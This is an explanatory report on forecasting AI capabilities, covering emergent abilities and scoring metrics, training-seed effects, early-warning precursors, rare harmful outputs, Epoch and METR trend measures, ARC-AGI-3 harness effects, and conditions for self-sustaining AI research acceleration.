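Researchers tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio matters using models trained on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. This held more often on benchmarks with a high ratio, and the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Noise accounted for less of the variation in the errors of predicted scores, about 43%. Less noisy benchmarks would therefore improve forecasts, but much of the error has other causes. Choosing the better of two collections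 is also easier than predicting what a model will be able to do.

These fixes don't help much if every small model scores no better than chance. The scores then form a flat line, which can't be used to predict whether or when larger models will do better.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. They collected dozens of examples and concluded that forecasters could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

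Accuracy at arithmetic rose sharply between the smaller and larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes its accuracy at adding three-digit numbers as 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues report that Google's LaMDA models improved just as sharply on similar sums, but only at about five times the compute GPT-3 needed. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues warn that better data could lower it.

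Some techniques also helped only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with maths problems only once the model had around 100 billion parameters. Training to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. Other researchers soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size it required depended partly on the method.

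Another of their examples shows the risk of reading too much into a failure. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM beat chance, so GPT-3 had failed because of its scale rather than its design.

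This raised a safety concern, because a dangerous ability might also appear with no sign of it in smaller models.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a model has the same probability, *p*, of getting each token of an answer right, and that mistakes are independent. If the scoring rule gives credit only when all *n* tokens are right, then:

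chance of success = pⁿ

For an answer ten tokens long, the results are as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily as the model improves. The middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model has not changed suddenly. A small test makes the jump look more sudden. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will usually get none of 100 questions right, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

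Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, every model did better than chance. Many of the claimed cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and they found that over 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit or none for a multiple-choice answer. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, which had never shown any, by scoring the networks on whether they classified several images in a row correctly.

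The missing sizes matter too. At the time of the experiment, researchers could use GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters but nothing in between. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.80 to 0.90 would then take about 12 times the compute, and going from 0.90 to 0.99 would take roughly another 2,500 times. The rise looks sudden on a chart with a logarithmic axis, but developers might need years of growing budgets to achieve it. Finding out whether successive frontier models have in fact jumped in ability requires measurements over time.

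Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quotes him as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper explicitly states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, and it concludes only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. It also notes that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

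### What the arithmetic leaves open

The argument explains why an ability can look sudden, but people often need the whole task done. A program with one wrong token may not run. If instructions for breaking into a computer are only 90% correct, they are of little use to an attacker unless somebody can fix the rest. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing in many practical and policy settings. The harm would then appear as suddenly as the strict score suggests.

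Still, a forecaster is much better off knowing the underlying smooth measure. A prototype that completes a ten-step task 11% of the time may be getting each step right 80% of the time, and a forecaster can track the per-step rate long before the completion rate looks impressive. But real tasks do not come with a known number of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. It would need 99.9% accuracy per step to complete the longer task 90% of the time. A model that can detect and correct its own mistakes will do better than these figures.

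Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on MMLU and a set of Chinese exam questions, using accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probability a model assigned to the right answer. All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and a benchmark of common-sense questions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a small model produced, changed abruptly at the same point.

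Wei and colleagues had already seen part of what Schaeffer's team later found. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer was improving even in models whose scores were still at chance. But they noted that this did not allow anyone to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. That objection has held up better than the original claim of unpredictability, because a forecaster who sees a smooth measure improving still needs to know how much it must improve before the scores rise.

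The dispute is partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability is emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. A forecaster can avoid the question by reporting both scores. The choice of score explains the apparent jumps well in arithmetic and in many of the BIG-Bench cases, but results on exam questions suggest that it does not explain all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

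### Luck in training

More recent experiments have found that chance is another source of jumps. A number called the seed determines the random parameters a model starts training with, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models with many random seeds and found that on some tasks the models either learned the task or failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained just one model at each size could see a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds. The split persisted under a continuous measure of loss, so strict scoring cannot fully explain it.

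They also found that the two groups first appeared at sizes well below the one at which most seeds succeeded, so a small model with a lucky seed may show an ability that larger models will have reliably. But if a fifth of the seeds succeed at some size, a developer who trains only one model has an 80% chance of missing the ability. With ten models, that chance falls to 11%.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and covers five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one test, a model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten succeeded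 at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful models learned at widely varying points in training, though larger ones tended to learn earlier. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a Transformer uses to predict the next one. A model contains many attention heads, and each can learn its own pattern, such as attending to the previous token. The team copied the attention patterns from a version of the model saved just after the leap into one saved just before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could already do almost everything the task required, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

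An artificial task tested the explanation more cleanly. The model received 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on just three of the first 16. Its overall loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time because it had learned which three digits determined one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct digits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

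This is good evidence that real, abrupt changes happen inside models. But the models were small, and the main tests required a single correct token. An ability such as running a long research project presumably depends on many patterns. A model might learn these at different times, so the whole ability would improve more gradually than any of its parts. One missing part could also hold back all the others.

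### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the scale at which models begin to succeed at a task, using only models below that threshold. They finetuned the models, which means training already trained models further on examples of a particular task. Finetuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in their prompt, and more finetuning examples lower that scale further. A forecaster can measure how the threshold shifts with the number of finetuning examples, then extrapolate to where it would be with almost none.

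They described the score on a task with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = base + slope × max(T − L, 0)

*L* is the model's loss on ordinary text, and *T* is the loss at which the ability appears. If *L* is above *T*, the last term is zero and the score stays at its base level. They assumed that *T* depends on the number of finetuning examples, *n*:

T = k × (log n)ᵃ + c

The researchers fitted both formulas to finetuned models, then set *n* to the handful of examples that a prompt normally contains. This gave the threshold for a model without finetuning.

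They fitted the formulas to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, which did little or no better than chance on four benchmarks. They then compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that had learned the tasks. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early the method would have worked, they repeated the test with less and less advanced copies. The method could predict the threshold from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and a set of school maths problems, and about half on the other two benchmarks.

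If a developer increases size and data together, four times the compute trains a model only twice as large. Even that lead depends on a generous definition of success, which allows an error of up to 0.1 in the loss. On the illustrative curve given earlier, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times the compute, so an error of that size could be as large as the lead, though the errors in the main predictions were well below 0.1. Snell and colleagues compare their result with an OpenAI forecast that covered a thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI's small models had already begun to improve on the tasks in its forecast, and the difference in range shows how much harder it is to predict performance before improvement begins.

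They also made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models had almost no success on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The method predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, within a range of 250 to 500 billion. The other four thresholds were for abilities that larger models were already known to have, so the method has not yet been shown to predict a new one.

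Snell and colleagues also don't know why the method works. Finetuning might speed up a change that would have happened anyway in a larger model, or it might bring out an ability the small model already had. In the second case, a developer who finetunes a model on a dangerous task learns about that model as well as its successors, because anyone able to finetune it could bring out the same ability.

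### Precursors inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues object to inferring emergence from test scores. They explain that in the study of complex systems, the word refers to a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of how the system works, and that this need not appear abruptly. They would apply it to language models only where researchers had found such a change inside the network. Their argument is about definitions, but it also suggests a way to predict abilities. If an ability depends on an internal structure that forms earlier, that structure could serve as a leading indicator, a measurable sign that reliably appears before the ability does.

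Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, an ability whose workings researchers already understood. Induction means noticing that a sequence is repeating and continuing it. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Before a model can do this, it has to form an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe asked whether the formation of that head could be used to predict when induction would appear.

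The preprint has a single author, who trained very small Transformers on artificial languages using one consumer graphics card. In the main experiment, 30 models differed only in their random seeds. Another 15 could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. Such models are valuable for measuring how often an indicator raises a false alarm, which most work on early warnings never does.

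The 30 models formed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The precursor typically appeared 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way. None of the blocked models set off an alarm. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new models. It predicted when induction would appear, within its stated range, in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 out of 10 with a different language.

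Howe next designed a language to make the rule fail. Knowing the previous token was useful in this language even when nothing repeated, so models could form the precursor for reasons unrelated to induction. Ten models in this group could not learn induction, and the bare precursor gave a false alarm in all ten. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule had dropped to 1, because it now appeared whether or not the ability would follow.

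The alarm was more reliable under a stricter rule that required both the precursor and early improvement at copying repeated text. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked the ten successful ones perfectly. Another weakness was that the gap between precursor and ability depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap, so a fixed warning of 975 steps would have been badly wrong. The ratio of the alarm time to the time the model needed to learn induction was steadier, at about 84% across 80 runs. A forecast based on that ratio was correct in all five runs of a new test.

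The evidence for a relationship in these small models is strong, and Howe's account of the failed predictions makes it more credible, but it is much weaker as evidence about large models. Howe notes that researchers do not know the precursors of most abilities they worry about, and that a leading laboratory normally has only one run of its largest model and no blocked version to compare it with. The trap language also suggests that an early sign used to set a safety threshold may be reliable only until something else causes models to develop it.

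### Rare harmful outputs

Ten blocked runs without a false alarm also do not establish that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 26%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten runs. The same problem arises when a developer tests a model for harmful outputs and finds none, and the stakes are higher in that case because the public may use the model millions of times a day.

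If each request has a probability *q* of producing a harmful output, and requests are independent, then:

chance of at least one in m requests = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If *q* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of finding the problem, whereas ten million requests from the public will almost certainly produce it. The formula also gives the highest plausible *q* after *n* test requests with no harmful output, which is about 3 / *n* at 95% confidence.

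| Tests with no harmful output | Highest plausible rate | Harmful outputs in ten million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |

Developers cannot always run ten million tests, and a count of harmful outputs would usually be zero. They can learn more from each test by estimating the probability of a harmful output. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so a tester can calculate how likely it was to produce a particular harmful sentence, even if it produced something else. If a harmful answer could take many forms, the tester can run the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the answer is harmful. Both methods replace a pass-or-fail result with a continuous one, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for arithmetic.

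The tester can then extrapolate from the worst prompts. Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Running each of those prompts once would almost certainly produce nothing harmful. But the highest probability grows tenfold each time the number of prompts does. If that continued, the most dangerous of ten million prompts would have a one-in-ten chance.

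This extends the line by a factor of 1,000 beyond the data, so small errors near the measurements can become large ones far away, a weakness Lourie and colleagues also found in loss curves. The pattern must also bend eventually, since no probability can exceed 1. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the public will use. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and one who adjusts a prompt after a partial success can reach the dangerous end of the range in far fewer than ten million attempts.

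## Telling a jump from a trend at the frontier

To find out whether the newest AI system has already departed from the trend, an analyst has to compare successive frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The analyst chooses a measure, fits a trend to the earlier models, and works out what that trend predicted for the new model's release date:

surplus = measured score − predicted score

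Dividing the surplus over the trend by the yearly rate of progress converts it into years of progress, as AI Impacts did for ships and explosives. A surplus smaller than the measurement error is not evidence of a jump.

### Epoch AI's index

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend, because models can go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed the approach, which uses a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

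expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on one with a slope of 0.21. Scores are close to 100% for models far above the benchmark's difficulty and close to 0% for models far below it, so they barely distinguish the models within either group.

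The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5, the highest yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 on 3 September, 86 days later. At 15 points a year, the frontier would have gained 3.5 points in that time and reached 166. Astra scored about one point more than that, which is equivalent to 24 days of progress.

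Astra's surplus is well within the error. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, so the starting point alone is uncertain by about three points either way. Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI says it fits all the results together, so new data can change a model's score even when that model's own results haven't changed. In June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both had risen by about 1.5 points, which is more than Astra's surplus. Comparing Fable 5's June score with Astra's September score would give a surplus of about 2.5 points, or 60 days, most of it from the revision.

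Measuring from a single earlier model is also risky, because that model may have been above or below trend. The September table contains 13 record-setting reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. A straight line fitted to their scores rises 14.2 points a year and predicts 165.3 for Astra's release date. Astra scored 1.7 points higher, which puts it about 44 days ahead of the trend. OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 were almost as far above the same line, so Astra still doesn't stand out.

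More recent scores are harder to compare with these because the scale appears to have shifted. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, now lists the original GPT-4 at 122, whereas the September table had it at 126.2. Globaia lists the frontier at 174, seven points higher than in September, but an analyst would need both frontier scores from the same edition before calling the difference a jump.

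A higher index score may also be a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress in more familiar units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

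chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

*t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and METR says agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The suite also has few of the messy tasks that benchmarks tend to neglect, and its human times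 are those of a capable newcomer rather than someone who already knows the project.

METR's January 2026 data give three growth rates, depending on which models the trend includes. The last column below extends each trend by eight months from GPT-5's revised horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon in April 2026 |
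|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 23 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 13 hours |
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold | 8 hours |

The three doubling times differ because horizons have not grown at a steady rate since 2019. The longer windows include years of slower progress, so they show slower growth. A model with a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 would therefore be well ahead of the long trend but behind the recent one. The recent trend is more relevant if the change of pace is real and lasting, but it is based on fewer models.

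The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its task suite. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. GPT-5's revision equals more than half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the fastest of the three rates. A change of tasks could therefore account for a new model appearing two months ahead of trend.

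In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A chart by Poleg, which uses METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days over the full series and 129 days since 2023, so the longer trends have barely moved. When Epoch AI launched its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, that means a doubling about every four months, which is similar to METR's rate since 2023.

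*How to game the METR plot* argues that the smoothness of METR's trend is partly a product of the method. Because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. This criticism weakens any claim that an individual model landed exactly where the trend predicted, but it doesn't explain a rise from minutes to hours.

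METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola, like the one that described British warships before the *Great Eastern*, could have been a sign of runaway growth. METR sees no slowdown in the data either, but it warns that a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential at the start.

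### Where the measurements run out

A task suite can measure only up to the length of its longest tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks in the suite, the fitted curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond the data, and a handful of results can move that point a long way. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

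METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top is about six and a half times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which would take eight months at the fastest rate in the table and 17 months at the slowest. The interval includes the predictions of the two faster trends and only just excludes that of the slowest, so the model could be behind the recent trend, on it, or well ahead of it.

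In June, METR gave three values instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust. Such results can't show whether a model's capability has jumped, because a model that could do two days of skilled work and one that could do a month's work might both pass almost everything in the suite. Longer tasks would help measure more capable models, but each expert attempt at a month-long task costs a month's pay.

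### ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic recent rise in a benchmark score was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which created the benchmark. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. The best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day.

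The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

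OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its model's low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

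Even so, the tools don't account for the whole rise. In the Standard harness on the official games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% eight weeks later. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The adapter results also suggest that Astra was much better at these games. With similar memory settings, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra 98.6%, although Sol was playing the public games and Astra the official ones.

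Using the same harness for every model does not completely separate the model from its tools, because some models may depend more than others on features the harness lacks. Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 5 and Sol within about half an ECI point of each other, yet Opus 5 got 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times Sol's score. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims that its own harness raised Opus 5's score to 99.95%, though nobody appears to have verified this. If the claim is true, a model released in July could already complete nearly all the games, and much of September's leap came from better tools.

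The percentage scale also exaggerates part of the rise. In Epoch's formula, the log-odds of the score *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), increase linearly with capability. ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple pass rates, so converting them to log-odds is only an illustration.

| Model, in the Standard harness | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
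| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The steps grow from 7 to 22 to 33 percentage points, but shrink from 2.8 to 1.6 to 1.4 in log-odds. Progress didn't slow down, since the first step took more than three months and the last about six weeks, but it looks much less explosive in log-odds than in percentage points. Someone who followed only the percentages would have seen very little change until the summer.

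*General capability* argues that no measure of AI ability has natural units, and that the intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depend on modelling assumptions. Similarly, a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Epoch AI accepts a version of this, noting that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI.

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", though it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The description is reasonable for these games. Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and Astra's score on Epoch's much broader index was within about six weeks of the trend. The evidence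 fits a large improvement at one kind of task better than a jump in general ability.

A jump that comes from tools can still be dangerous because, as with finetuning, anyone who finds better settings can bring out an ability that the usual tests missed. Analysts should therefore keep the harness fixed when measuring a trend, but use the best one available when testing whether a model is dangerous. Researchers call this effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test "elicitation."

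### The acceleration of 2024

A single model can be on trend even if the trend has become steeper. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures, including ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. It estimated that the frontier ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since they arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

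The date of the break is less certain than the faster pace. Epoch AI says its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, though a real acceleration might be more gradual. The method has to choose one date even if the pace increased over a year. *General capability* raises a more basic objection to the 2024 acceleration, which is that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they test. If researchers keep writing tests for whatever models are about to learn, scores may rise faster than ability does.

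The first reasoning models are a better candidate for a jump than Astra. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130 in June 2024, and at 8 points a year the frontier should have reached 131.8 by 12 September. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that day, almost five points higher, which is about seven months of progress at the old rate. At the bottom of its 90% interval, it would be less than two months ahead. Even seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But progress was faster afterwards, as it was with superconductors in the late 1980s.

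Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry's claims, argued in 2026 that Mythos was near trend. He may well be right, but the scores available at the time support him less than they seem to. In April, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Mythos Preview at 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, close to the 159.5 or so that the line through Epoch's reasoning models predicts for early April. But according to an online summary, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many internal benchmarks with few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Epoch's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, and METR's interval is too wide to settle the matter.

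Even if he is, Mythos could be near a trend whose pace had nearly doubled two years earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro, which does have a score from Epoch, shows how much the choice of trend matters. It came out in April 2026, about six weeks ahead of the trend line through the reasoning models. Compared with a line that continues at 8 points a year from April 2024, it was more than two years early.

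## When AI that speeds up AI research would become self-sustaining

The faster trend since 2024 could have several causes, including more money and more chips, so a forecaster can't tell from the trend alone whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Good thought this speed-up would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if research has diminishing returns, with new ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

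Suppose each new AI does research twice as fast as the one that designed it. If each improvement takes three times as much research as the last, it will take one and a half times as long to arrive, and progress will slow down even though each AI is better than the one before. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much research as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress will speed up. Good's argument leaves out this growth in the difficulty of research.

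The omission matters because research tends to get harder. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour over time to maintain the same rate of progress.

### A threshold that physicists can measure in advance

Nuclear physicists deal with a similar threshold, and they can measure how far away it is. In Yudkowsky's reactor example, the total number of neutrons from a single starting one climbs as *k*, the average number that each neutron leads to, approaches 1. Rearranging the formula for that total gives:

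1 / total = 1 − *k*

Workers can therefore calculate how close they are to the threshold by counting neutrons. If the total rises from 10 to 20 to 40 as they add fuel, *k* has risen from 0.9 to 0.95 to 0.975, and they can stop before it reaches 1. Forecasters would like an equivalent number for AI that is below 1 while the effects of each improvement fade and above 1 once those effects begin to compound.

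The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Neutrons are identical and can be counted, but researchers have no agreed unit of AI capability. Each discovery in AI may also make the next one harder, whereas splitting one atom does not make the next noticeably harder to split. Finally, AI companies keep hiring staff and buying chips, which is like feeding more and more neutrons into a reactor from outside. That would raise the neutron count even if *k* were far below 1.

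Ord uses "generation time", a term borrowed from population growth, disease and chain reactions, for the time an improvement takes to go once around the loop. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but Ord thinks many AI loops could take months or years. That would give people longer to react, but very few generations from which to estimate *k*.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

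Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, set out to precisely define the threshold for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. Beyond this threshold, AI keeps improving faster and faster even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If new methods let a developer train an equally capable AI system with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Measured by the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

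The growth rate of *A* is the improvement made in a year divided by *A*. If *A* rises by 1%, the growth rate rises only if yearly improvement rises by more than 1%. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if the total elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to *A* is greater than one.

Existing algorithms affect new ones in two ways. They have a direct effect, *d*, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also have an indirect effect through AI. Better algorithms make models more capable, with elasticity *p*, and more capable models find new algorithms faster, with elasticity *q*. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so the condition is:

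*d* + *p* × *q* > 1

Suppose *d* is 0.4, *p* is 2 and *q* is 0.2. A 1% rise in *A* then increases the yearly amount of improvement by 0.4% directly and 0.4% through AI. The total of 0.8% is less than the 1% rise in *A*, so growth slows unless the company adds staff or compute. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *q* rises to 0.35, the total is 1.1% and growth speeds up even without more staff or compute.

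In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find it too weak on its own. Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on the loop through AI capabilities.

### The estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15%

Nobody has measured *q*, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into quantities that are easier to estimate. They combine human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and require that:

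return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which gives a value of 6.5 in their model's units.

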